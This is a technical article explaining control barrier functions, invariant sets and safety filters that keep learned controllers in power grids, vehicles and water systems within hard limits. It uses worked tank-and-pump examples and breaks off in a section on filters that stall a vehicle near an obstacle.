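# Control barrier functions and invariant sets as hard safety limits on learned controllers in power grids, vehicles and industrial plants

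## Learned controllers in infrastructure, and what a hard constraint is

A control barrier function is a mathematical test for the next action of an automatic controller. Engineers build the test from a description of the machine or network and a set of states they regard as safe, such as water levels below the rim of a tank or grid frequencies close to 50 hertz. If the description is right and every action passes the test, the system stays within the safe states. The method took its present form between 2014 and 2017. It has attracted interest partly because of the spread of learned policies, which are controllers, usually neural networks, whose rule for choosing actions comes from data or from trial and error. Such a policy can perform well for months and still break a limit in a new situation, and an engineer cannot find that situation by reading the network's weights.

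### The control loop

An automatic controller works in a loop. At a water tower, a sensor measures the level, the controller uses the measurement to set the pump speed, and the pump changes the inflow. The town also draws water, at a rate the controller does not control. The sensor then measures the new level and the loop repeats. Control engineers call the level the state, the pump speed the action (or input), the pump the actuator and the town's demand the disturbance. In a larger system the state is a long list of numbers, which for part of a power grid might include the voltages, the flows on the lines and the charge of every battery.

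A model of the dynamics predicts the next state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write this model as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that puts control theory and machine learning into one notation. Here x is the state, u is the action, w is the disturbance and k is the time step. For a water tower with vertical walls, f calculates the new level by subtracting the demand from the inflow, multiplying by the length of the step, dividing by the floor area and adding the result to the old level.

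Even in this system, the controller must act before the level reaches the limit, because actuators take time to respond. Suppose the floor measures 100 square metres and the pump delivers 0.2 cubic metres a second and takes 50 seconds to slow evenly to a standstill. During those 50 seconds it delivers another 5 cubic metres, which raises the level by 5 centimetres if nobody draws water. If the limit is 5 metres and the controller orders the stop at 4.99 metres, the level will then reach 5.04 metres. The written limit defines the *constraint set*, which here contains every level up to 5 metres. The *safe set* is the smaller part of it in which the actuators can keep the system indefinitely. With the pump at full speed, the safe set ends at 4.95 metres.

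The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a 2001 United States statute that defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists 16 sectors, including energy, water, transportation, chemicals and critical manufacturing. The European Parliament's *Resilience of critical entities* (2022), a summary of the EU directive, describes critical entities as providers of services that are crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. In such systems, a controller's bad action can harm people who have no say in how the plant runs, and an operator can rarely let a controller learn from mistakes on the real system.

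### How a reward becomes a policy

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The designer defines a reward, a number that scores each step. For the water tower, the reward could be a bonus for adequate pressure minus the cost of the pump's electricity. A learning program then tries actions, usually in a simulator, records the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. After many trials, the policy may pump at night, when electricity is cheap, even though nobody programmed it to.

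*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines the learning program's goal as finding the policy π that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). R is the reward for moving from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ with action aₜ, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The formula contains no limits, so an overflowing tower affects the choice of policy only as far as it lowers the reward.

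Grid operators still have reasons to want such policies. According to Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, wind and solar generation, storage and power electronics make grids less predictable, and the optimisation problems used to control them require more computation. A trained network replaces much of that work with one quick calculation. Speed matters most for inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the alternating-current grid and can change their output in a fraction of a second. Operators also hope to reduce cost and energy use in tasks such as economic dispatch (sharing demand among generators as cheaply as possible), electric vehicle charging and building energy management. These motives do not establish how much any operator has saved. Su and colleagues also consider conventional reinforcement learning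 an unacceptable risk in energy systems, because the program may enter unsafe states during training and the trained policy may choose unsafe actions.

### What testing cannot establish

An operator could run the policy in a simulator for a long time and install it only if it violates no limits. This finds many faults, and any sensible operator would do it, but it cannot show that none remain. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) explains that exhaustive simulation is impossible because a continuous state can take infinitely many values, and the system's uncertainties add more.

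Even coarse sampling leaves too many states to check. Ten state variables with 100 values each make 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years. This count leaves out the sequences of disturbances that can follow each starting state, and the states between samples, where a neural network's output may change sharply.

Random tests support only a modest statistical claim. If 10,000 independent simulated days pass without a breach, the usual calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 days. At a rate just under that bound, one site would still have a breach about every nine years, and 10,000 sites running the same policy would have about three a day. The estimate also assumes that simulated days resemble real ones, but simulators are most likely to be wrong about the days that matter, such as those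 with a storm, a burst main or a failed sensor. If the policy is retrained, the tests have to be run again from the start.

A proof covers all the states at once, but it depends on the model. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. An operator with a proof therefore has to check whether the model includes the bad case, instead of whether the tests did.

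### Three promises about a limit

People use the phrase "safe policy" for promises of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish them using a constraint function c, which is zero or negative while the system stays within the limit. For the water tower, c is the level minus 5 metres.

A *hard constraint* requires c ≤ 0 at every step. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) defines hard constraints as those that "must not be violated under any condition". Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it behind other traffic. The paper's hard constraint is that the distance to the car in front, in metres, must be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. The driver's chosen speed is a *soft constraint*, which the controller pursues only as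 far as the hard constraint allows.

A probabilistic constraint requires that c ≤ 0 with at least a stated probability p. Brunke and colleagues apply p to each time step, so with one-second steps a p of 99.9 percent permits an average of 86 seconds of violation a day. Su and colleagues describe a version that applies p to the cost accumulated over a whole run, which is a different guarantee even when p is the same.

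The weakest of these guarantees keeps the expected sum of violations over a run below a set limit. Su and colleagues report one such measure of violation for voltage control, which is how far the voltage at each point of the network strays outside a band of 5 percent either side of nominal. If the limit for one point were an average excess of 0.01 percent of nominal, the voltage there could be 10 percent away from nominal for nearly three minutes every day and still meet it. Because the limit applies to the expected value, a single bad day could be much worse.

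The guarantee an operator needs depends on what a violation would damage. Su and colleagues accept constraints that hold only on average for planning, for scheduling loads, and for certain voltage and line limits that tolerate a short excess. They write that most constraints in a power system must hold at every instant. They class equipment limits, storage capacities and the balance of power at each node as typically hard, and a driver's satisfaction with electric car charging as soft. They identify the main difficulty as keeping the next *state* within its range, because the grid responds nonlinearly to actions. Keeping the *action* within its range is easy, since the designer can exclude forbidden settings from the policy's options.

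A hard constraint is a guarantee that holds only under the assumptions of its proof. A proof for a pump that stops in 50 seconds does not cover the same pump once wear has stretched the time to 80. A controller can also satisfy a hard constraint without being useful. For example, a pump that never starts will never flood the tower. Computer scientists have distinguished safety from liveness since Leslie Lamport's work of 1977 (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, *Control Barrier Functions*, 2019). Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. An operator who installs a learned policy wants it to provide liveness, but still needs something to guarantee safety.

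### Acting on the training or on the action

Designers can try to teach a controller to respect limits during training. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system breaks or approaches a limit. The policy learns to avoid the penalty, then acts alone after training. A related method, constrained training, maximises the reward while keeping an expected cost under a budget. Penalties are easy to add, but Su and colleagues find that they often struggle to enforce a grid's physical limits. Brunke and colleagues place them at their lowest level of safety, where the designer only encourages the policy to respect the constraint.

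The alternative is to intervene on each action while the system runs. A *safety filter* between the policy and the actuators lets safe actions through and replaces the others. The guarantee then depends on the filter and its model, so the policy itself can be opaque. Fisac and Akametalu (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested such a filter on a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. The filter used reachability analysis, which works out the states from which a controller can still avoid breaching a safety limit. It intervened only when the safety calculation required it or when new observations cast doubt on that calculation. The quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the filter's model treated it as a single point of mass. It also backed away safely from a strong disturbance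 that the experimenters introduced in flight. The experiment shows that a filter can protect real hardware while a policy is still learning, although a substation is a very different system from one small aircraft.

### From Nagumo's theorem to the barrier filter

The mathematics behind barrier filters began in May 1942, when Mitio Nagumo of the Imperial University of Osaka presented a paper in German on the necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution of a differential equation to remain in a set where it starts. Control engineers now call this property forward invariance. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues give the modern form of the conditions for a set with a smooth boundary. Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary.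 The set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, which can be checked without solving the equation. Bony, Brezis and others later found the same conditions independently.

The idea returned in the 2000s as a tool for verification. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie studied systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a heated room with a thermostat. Their barrier certificate is a function that is positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every starting state, and that cannot go from zero or below to positive as the system moves, under any disturbance in a given range. If such a function exists, the system cannot reach an unsafe state from any starting state, and proving this does not require calculating the system's paths. If polynomials describe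 the system, a computer can search for the function. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), by Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas, also gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

A certificate is used to verify a controller that already exists. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extended the idea to systems whose control input has yet to be chosen, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues credit them with the first definition of a control barrier function. In essence, the 2007 condition required an action that keeps h from decreasing at all, which is stricter than safety requires. If h is the distance between the water level and the limit, a controller that met the condition everywhere could never fill the tower, because raising the level reduces h.

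The 2014 paper on cruise control loosened the condition so that the system may approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. It also turned the choice of action into a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints that a computer can solve at every step. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) proved in a longer paper, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, published in a journal in 2017, that under mild assumptions about the set the looser condition is both necessary and sufficient for invariance. They demonstrated the method in simulations of cruise control and lane keeping.

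By 2019 Ames, Coogan and colleagues were presenting the program as a way to correct any given controller by finding the allowed action closest to the one it proposed. That controller can be a neural network. Kushwaha and Biron report that since 2017 research on combining control barrier functions with reinforcement learning has moved decisively towards methods that learn without a model of the system. Commercial software now supports this kind of filter. *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, in MathWorks' R2026b documentation, explains how to place one between a baseline controller and a simulated plant.

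## Forward invariance and the barrier condition

A barrier filter tests only the next action, but its guarantee covers all future time because of a theorem about sets that a system cannot leave. A simple tank example shows how the theorem works.

The tank has vertical walls, a floor of 10 square metres and a level limit of 5 metres. Water leaves at a constant 0.5 cubic metres a minute. A learned policy chooses the inflow q, anywhere from 0 to 2 cubic metres a minute, and the pump follows at once, unlike the water tower's pump, which took 50 seconds to stop. If L is the level in metres, then

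L̇ = (q − 0.5) / 10,

where the dot means the rate of change, here per minute. At full inflow the level rises 15 centimetres a minute, so a tank that starts at 4 metres overflows after 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

### Sets that a system cannot leave

Forward invariance, the property that a system never leaves a set it starts in, depends on the controller as well as the system. If the controller always pumps 0.5 cubic metres a minute into a tank that drains at the same rate, the level never changes, so the levels up to 5 metres form a forward invariant set. If it always pumps 2 cubic metres a minute, the level eventually rises above 5 metres, so the same set is no longer forward invariant.

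Before choosing a controller, it helps to know whether a suitable one exists. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call a set *control invariant* if, from each of its states, some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set for ever. The set of levels up to 5 metres is control invariant because the pump can always match the outflow. If the pump could not run below 0.8 cubic metres a minute, the level would rise by at least 3 centimetres a minute whatever the policy did, and no starting level would stay safe for ever.

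A set is *robust controlled-invariant* if a controller can keep the system inside it under every disturbance within a stated bound. If the outflow can vary between 0.2 and 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the set is still invariant, but at 5 metres the pump must now deliver no more than 0.2, because the outflow could drop to that rate at any moment. If rain could also add 0.3 cubic metres a minute, the tank could overflow even with the pump switched off, and no robust set would exist. According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a controller can guarantee that its constraints hold for all time under bounded disturbances if and only if the state lies in such a set.

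### Nagumo's condition

Nagumo's theorem reduces invariance to a check at the boundary of the set. At every boundary state, the motion must point inward or along the boundary.

Let h again be positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, and let it be negative outside. The gradient ∇h lists how much h changes for a small change in each state variable, so the rate of change of h is ḣ = ∇h(x)·ẋ. Nagumo's condition is

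ḣ ≥ 0 at every state where h(x) = 0.

For a system with a control input, Wang and colleagues require that some permitted action achieves this at each boundary state. In the tank, h = 5 − L is the remaining margin in metres and ḣ = (0.5 − q)/10, so at 5 metres the inflow must not exceed the outflow. If there are disturbances, the chosen action must satisfy the inequality for every one of them.

The formula can fail where h has zero slope on the boundary. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives a counterexample in which a single state variable x falls at a constant rate, ẋ = −1, and h = x³, so the safe states are those with x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the curve x³ is flat, so ḣ is zero and the inequality holds, but x passes through zero and leaves the safe set. For this reason, the standard theorems assume that ∇h is never zero on the boundary.

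### From the boundary to the whole set

A controller that obeyed only Nagumo's condition could run the pump at 2 cubic metres a minute until the level reached exactly 5 metres, and would then have to cut the flow to 0.5 instantly. Konda and colleagues point out that a rule that applies only on the boundary can make the controller discontinuous and sensitive to errors in the model and the sensors. In their 2017 journal paper, Ames and colleagues note that an earlier method, invariance control, had this weakness. Its control law jumps at the boundary and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth.

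Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, as the 2007 definition in effect did, would remove the jump, but the tank could never fill. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) explain in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that this rule is stricter than necessary because it also makes every smaller set h ≥ c invariant, when safety requires only that the set h ≥ 0 be invariant. The modern condition lets h fall, but only more slowly as the margin shrinks, so it avoids the jump and still allows the tank to fill.

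The definition applies to systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here u is the action, f describes what the system does when the action is zero, and g describes how the action changes that motion. For the tank, f is −0.05 metres a minute and g is 0.1, so an inflow of 2 contributes 0.2 metres a minute. A continuously differentiable function h is a *control barrier function* if, for every state x in the safe set, the input limits allow some action u with

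∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is ḣ. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice multiplies h by a positive constant, also written α, and turns the barrier condition into ḣ ≥ −αh. On the boundary h = 0, so the right side is zero and the inequality becomes Nagumo's, ḣ ≥ 0.

The inequality is linear in u, so the actions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary in action space, and a quadratic program can easily find the one nearest to the policy's proposal.

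### Why h never becomes negative

For a linear α the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the actions satisfy ḣ ≥ −αh at all times. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate the product:

d/dt [e^(αt) h] = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh) ≥ 0.

The product therefore never decreases. At time zero it equals h(0), so at any later time e^(αt) h(t) ≥ h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt).

The exponential is always positive, so if h starts above zero, it cannot reach zero in finite time. If h starts at zero, it cannot become negative, but proving this takes more care because the proof uses the inequality wherever the state might go. Wang and colleagues handle this case by either assuming a nonzero gradient on the boundary or requiring the inequality to hold slightly outside the set as well.

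Konda and colleagues use a similar comparison when α is a curve, showing that h never falls below the lowest solution of the one-variable equation ẇ = −α(w) with the same starting value. This protects the set only if α is not too steep near zero. In the counterexample with h = x³, the curve α(h) = 3h^(2/3) satisfies the barrier condition at every safe state, yet x still leaves the set. With a linear α, the condition becomes −3x² ≥ −αx³, which fails for every x between 0 and 3/α.

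Ames and colleagues proved in 2017 that the condition is also necessary when the set is closed and bounded. For each r, they take the fastest rate at which h decreases among states in the set with a margin of r or less, and choose an α(r) at least that large. In an unbounded set there may be no fastest rate, and they give an example of an invariant set for which no α works. The theorem shows only that a suitable α exists. A constant picked by the designer may be too small, leaving some safe states with no action that satisfies the condition.

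### What α controls

In the tank, the barrier condition is (0.5 − q)/10 ≥ −α(5 − L). Solving for the inflow gives

q ≤ 0.5 + 10αh.

The cap equals the outflow plus an allowance proportional to the remaining margin. The cap begins to restrict the pump at 3.5 metres when α = 0.1 per minute, and at 4.7 metres when α = 0.5 per minute.

| Level (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest inflow, α = 0.1 (m³/min) | Highest inflow, α = 0.5 (m³/min) |
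|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 (pump limit) |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 (pump limit) |
| 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both values of α protect the same set of levels, but the larger one lets the policy use up the margin faster. The margin can halve at most once every 6.9 minutes with α = 0.1 and once every 1.4 minutes with α = 0.5. If the policy fills the tank as fast as possible from 4 metres, the level reaches 4.95 metres in 30 minutes with the smaller α and in just over 8 minutes with the larger.

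A large α therefore lets the policy act unchanged for longer and then corrects it more sharply. With α = 0.5, the cap falls from 2.0 to 0.5 cubic metres a minute over the last 30 centimetres. An error of 1 centimetre in the measured level then shifts the cap by 0.05 cubic metres a minute, compared with 0.01 when α = 0.1. As α grows, the rule approaches Nagumo's boundary condition, which makes a sudden cut at the limit.

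### Controllers that act in steps

A digital controller measures the state, sets an action and holds it until the next step, so the continuous formula can fail. At 4 metres with α = 0.1, the formula allows an inflow of 1.5, and holding that inflow for 15 minutes would raise the level to 5.5 metres.

Nagumo's boundary check does not help either, because a level that moves in steps can go from 4.9 to 5.1 metres without ever being measured at 5. The discrete-time condition instead puts a floor under the next value of h:

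h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

Applying the discrete-time condition k times gives h after k steps ≥ (1 − η)ᵏ h(0), so h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this form and notes that smaller values of η keep the state further from the boundary. With η = 1, h may fall to zero in one step. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) proves that the existence of a barrier function is necessary and sufficient for invariance in discrete time too.

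For a step of Δt minutes, the tank's cap becomes q ≤ 0.5 + 10ηh/Δt. With one-minute steps and η = 0.1, the caps are the same as those in the table for α = 0.1. With 15-minute steps, the cap at a level of 4 metres is only 1.17 cubic metres a minute even when η = 1, and filling at that rate brings the level to exactly 5 metres at the end of the step. A designer can match the continuous guarantee at the sampling instants by setting η = 1 − e^(−αΔt), a special case of a conversion that Wang and colleagues describe. For α = 0.1 and one-minute steps, η is about 0.095.

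The discrete condition covers only the sampling instants, and Wang and colleagues advise designers to consider what happens between them. The tank stays safe between samples because, under a constant inflow, its level moves in a straight line from one safe value to the next. Wang and colleagues also point out that finding the nearest safe action in discrete time is generally a nonconvex problem, which is harder to solve than a quadratic program.

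### What the proof assumes

The theorem for continuous time rests on five assumptions about the system and its controller:

- The designer knows the dynamics, meaning f and g, exactly. The tank's cap contains the floor area and the outflow, and a wrong value for either gives a wrong cap.
- The controller knows the current state exactly. It calculates h and the cap from the true level, with no error or delay.
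- The action is continuous. The controller updates it at every instant, and it varies with the state without jumps. The usual technical requirement is local Lipschitz continuity, which means that in any small region the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. The system's equation then has exactly one solution from each starting state, and the guarantee lasts as long as that solution exists.
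- Every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the barrier condition and the input limits together.
- The system starts inside the safe set.

The safe set must also lie within the constraint set, or the proof would protect the wrong states.

Most of the design work goes into ensuring that an admissible action exists everywhere. Xu and colleagues observe that this holds automatically if the actuators have no limits and the action always affects ḣ. Real actuators have limits, and some actions do not directly affect ḣ. If the policy set the pump's acceleration instead of its flow, for example, the present action would not immediately affect how fast the level rises, and the designer would need a different h.

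A system that starts outside the set can return to it, because the barrier condition requires h to rise whenever h is negative. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues stress the practical value of this property: if noise or modelling errors push the system out, the same rule drives it back. At 5.1 metres with α = 0.1, the tank's inflow is capped at 0.4 cubic metres a minute, which is less than the outflow, so the level falls. Recovery works only while the actuators can deliver what the condition requires. At 5.2 metres with α = 0.5, the required inflow is minus 0.5 cubic metres a minute, which the pump cannot deliver because it can only reduce the inflow to zero.

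## How a safety filter corrects a controller's action

A safety filter can check each action the policy proposes against the barrier condition. It usually replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.

### One control step

In the tank with the 5-metre limit, one step with α = 0.1 per minute goes like this:

1. The sensor measures a level of 4 metres, so the margin h is 1 metre.
2. The policy proposes an inflow of 2.0 cubic metres a minute.
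3. The filter calculates that this inflow would shrink the margin by 0.15 metres a minute. The barrier condition allows at most αh, which is 0.1, so the proposal fails.
4. The filter sends the pump 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the allowed inflow nearest to 2.0.

If the policy had proposed 1.2, the pump would have received 1.2.

When there are several actuators, the filter finds the nearest action with a quadratic program. If uₚ is the policy's proposal, the program is

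minimise ½‖u − uₚ‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

With a single barrier condition and no input limits, a short formula gives the answer. Let s = ∇h·(f + guₚ) + α(h), the amount by which the proposal satisfies the condition. If s ≥ 0, the proposal stands. If s is negative, the action has to change until ḣ has risen by −s. Let a = gᵀ∇h, which lists how much each part of the action raises ḣ. The shortest correction points along a, because moving at right angles to a adds distance without changing ḣ. A step of λa raises ḣ by λ‖a‖², so λ must be −s/‖a‖². Both cases fit in one line:

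u = uₚ + (max(0, −s) / ‖a‖²) a.

For the tank, s = −0.15 + 0.1 = −0.05 and a = −0.1, so λ = 5 and the correction is −0.5. The formula fails if a is zero while s is negative. No action could help in that case, but the definition of a control barrier function rules it out.

"Nearest" depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose two pumps fill the tank, each delivering up to 1 cubic metre a minute, and the policy proposes full flow from both. The total has to fall from 2.0 to 1.5. If changes to the two pumps count equally, the program cuts each by 0.25. If the designer weights the squared change in the first pump's flow four times as heavily, the program cuts the first pump by 0.1 and the second by 0.4. Both corrections are safe, but one may reduce performance much more than the other.

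*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) takes the filter's weights from the action-value function Q(x, u), which estimates the total future reward after action u in state x. The weights are the negative second derivatives of Q at the proposed action, so the filter changes the action least in the directions where reward falls fastest. If Q is exactly quadratic and peaks at the proposed action, the filter chooses the safe action with the highest value. Otherwise the loss is at most L₂D³/(3μ³), where L₂ limits how fast the curvature of Q changes, μ² is its smallest curvature and D is the largest weighted correction. The bound requires Q to curve downwards around the proposed action, which ordinary training does not ensure. The safety guarantee holds even if the weights are poor, since they affect only the choice among allowed actions.

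### Building the goal into the program

The filter relies on the policy to pursue the goal. Ames and colleagues (2017) instead put the goal into the same program, using a control Lyapunov function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Requiring V̇ ≤ −cV makes V shrink exponentially, which brings the system to the target. For cruise control, V is the squared difference between the car's speed and the driver's chosen speed.

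Behind a slow car, there may be no wheel force that both brings a car towards its chosen speed at the required rate and keeps a safe distance, and a program with both conditions would then have no solution. Ames and colleagues relax the Lyapunov condition on speed to V̇ ≤ −cV + δ, add a penalty on δ² to the objective, and leave the barrier condition on distance unchanged. In their simulation, a car with a chosen speed of 22 metres a second starts 150 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres a second. It reaches its chosen speed when the gap allows and otherwise settles to the speed of the car in front.

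This first simulation did not limit wheel force, and the car accelerated and braked beyond typical comfort limits. Keeping the force within limits required a different barrier function. The paper proves that the action varies continuously with the state, but only for the program without force limits.

### Switching, projecting and rescaling

Finding the nearest allowed action is called projection. A simpler filter switches to a backup controller when the policy's next action would leave the backup unable to keep the system safe. For the two-pump tank, the backup could match the outflow by running each pump at 0.25 cubic metres a minute. Lin and Xu classify filters based on reachability analysis, such as the one Fisac and Akametalu flew on a quadrotor, as switching filters.

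Operators may already trust the backup controller, and the filter doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem to switch to it. However, switching discards the whole proposed action, including the harmless parts. In the tank, it would also cut the inflow suddenly at 5 metres, which the barrier condition avoids. Projection starts earlier and keeps as much of the proposed action as the barrier condition allows.

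*Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) uses a *gauge map* instead of a switch or an optimisation. The last layer of the neural network keeps each output between −1 and 1, so the output vector v always lies in a box. The gauge map then reshapes this box to fit the set of actions that are safe in the current state.

The map needs one action that is already known to be safe, which Tabas and Zhang take from a linear controller, Kx. Measured from that action, let the safe actions be the set Q of all w with Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ for every limit i. The gauge function compares v with the edge of Q in the same direction:

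γ(v) = maxᵢ (Fᵢ·v / gᵢ).

A value of 1 means that v lies on the edge, and a value of 2 means that it lies twice as far out. The action is then

u = Kx + (‖v‖∞ / γ(v)) v,

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest component of v, ignoring signs.

In the two-pump tank at 4 metres, the known safe action is 0.25 from each pump. From there, each pump can rise by 0.75 or fall by 0.25, and the total can rise by 1.0. If the network outputs (0.8, 0.4), the ratios for the upper limits are 0.8/0.75 = 1.07, 0.4/0.75 = 0.53 and 1.2/1.0 = 1.2. The ratios for the lower limits are negative, so the largest ratio, γ, is 1.2. The map multiplies the output by 0.8/1.2 to get (0.53, 0.27), and adding this to the safe action gives 0.78 and 0.52 for the two pumps. This action lies 80 percent of the way from the known safe action to the edge of the safe set, because the largest output was 0.8.

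Projection does not change safe proposals, so an engineer can add it to a trained policy. The gauge map changes almost every output, so the network has to be trained with the map in place. The map's advantage is that each safe action corresponds to exactly one network output, whereas projection turns single-pump proposals of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 all into 1.5.

Tabas and Zhang's guarantee applies to linear systems with bounded disturbances. It requires a robust controlled-invariant set with flat sides and a linear controller that keeps the system inside that set. A designer can treat nonlinear behaviour as an extra disturbance, but a larger disturbance leaves fewer safe actions.

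### Several limits at once

Real plants have many limits, and the filter can give each its own barrier condition in the same quadratic program. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) state in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that a locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies all the conditions keeps the system within all the limits. Such a controller may not exist, even if each limit has a valid barrier function.

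Suppose the tank's pump draws from a sump that also measures 10 square metres and receives 0.8 cubic metres of storm water a minute. Both the sump and the tank are 10 centimetres below their limits. With α = 0.1, the tank's condition allows an inflow of at most 0.6 cubic metres a minute, but the sump's condition requires at least 0.7, so no inflow satisfies both. Designers sometimes merge several barrier functions into one, but according to Mestres and colleagues, this may shrink the safe set and still does not generally guarantee that the program has a solution.

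A common way to keep the program solvable is to add a slack variable δ ≥ 0 to a barrier condition, making it ḣ ≥ −αh − δ, and to penalise δ in the objective. If only the sump's condition has slack, with a heavy penalty, the pump starts at 0.6 cubic metres a minute. The tank stays safe, but the sump overflows after about four and a half minutes. No controller could have protected both for long, since 0.8 cubic metres a minute enter and only 0.5 leave, but the designer can decide in advance which one overflows by choosing which condition has slack.

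With slack, the condition no longer guarantees that h stays positive. If δ never exceeds δₘₐₓ, h can fall as low as −δₘₐₓ/α. With α = 0.1, a slack of 0.01 metres a minute permits an overshoot of 10 centimetres. The penalty on δ does not cap it, and in the storm example δ keeps growing for as long as the storm lasts.

Slack can also cause a breach when the limits do not conflict. Suppose the single-pump tank's filter minimises (q − 2)² + pδ², where q is the inflow and p is the penalty weight. Squaring a very small δ makes its penalty negligible, so the filter always uses some slack. At 4 metres with p = 100, it returns 1.75, although 1.5 would meet the barrier condition without slack. If the policy keeps proposing 2.0, the level settles 1.5 metres above the limit with p = 100, and 1.5 centimetres above it with p = 10,000. A penalty proportional to δ instead of δ² avoids this if its weight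 is large enough. In this tank, a weight above 30 keeps δ at zero at every level up to 5 metres. Ames and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no slack in the barrier condition.

### Filters without a solver

A numerical solver may not finish before the next control step, and Mestres and colleagues note that aircraft makers would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario. Several recent filters therefore extend the one-condition formula to many conditions. If the filter knows which conditions the nearest action will meet exactly, it can treat them as equations and calculate the action directly, but identifying those conditions remains difficult.

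Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, starts by assuming that the corrected action will lie exactly at every limit the proposal violates. This assumption can be wrong. Suppose the two pumps share a 2-kilowatt supply, and a flow of 1 cubic metre a minute takes 2 kilowatts at the first pump and 1 at the second. The proposed full flow from both pumps breaks the power limit and the 1.5 cap on total flow. Meeting both limits exactly gives flows of 0.5 and 1.0. But flows of 0.6 and 0.8 are closer to the proposal and still satisfy both limits, using exactly 2 kilowatts with a total flow of 1.4.

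Goel's test detects such cases by checking that the candidate satisfies every condition and that the multipliers, which measure how hard each condition pushes on the action, are all nonnegative. In the pump example one multiplier is −0.5, so the candidate is safe but is not the safe action nearest to the controller's. The filter then tries other combinations of conditions until one passes.

In a simulation of a point mass moving past two round obstacles, this filter took an average of 17 microseconds per step, compared with 658 for a standard solver. The filter's slowest step took 3.8 milliseconds, and the solver's took 20.1. For a real controller, the slowest step matters more than the average, and with this simulation's 5-millisecond steps, the solver would have missed a deadline. The filter's speed advantage shrinks in larger problems because the number of combinations to search grows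 rapidly. With nine inputs and 54 conditions, Goel's search could have to try about 6.6 billion combinations.

Mestres and colleagues first try the combination that was correct at the previous step, since it usually still holds. They simulated three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, with 54 barrier conditions and 18 input limits. The filter needed the solver in 112 of 2,000 steps and was on average 6.74 times faster than solving the program at every step. An aircraft using this filter would still carry a solver, so the certification problem would remain.

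For a simulated aircraft with two control surfaces, a direct search replaced the solver and ran in 8 of 3,000 steps. The aircraft stayed within its limits, but the theorem did not guarantee this result because the filter used slack variables. The method also assumes that the program has a solution at every state and that the conditions met exactly are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

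### Stalls and endless loops

A filter that keeps a system safe can also stop it from reaching its target. Suppose a vehicle always steers straight towards its target, and a round obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred 3 metres from the target. If the vehicle starts on the far side of the obstacle, exactly in line with the obstacle's centre and the target, it stops at the obstacle's edge, 4 metres from the target. The policy commands only forward motion, which the filter cancels, so nothing moves the vehicle sideways. If the vehicle starts slightly to one side of that line, it slides around the obstacle.

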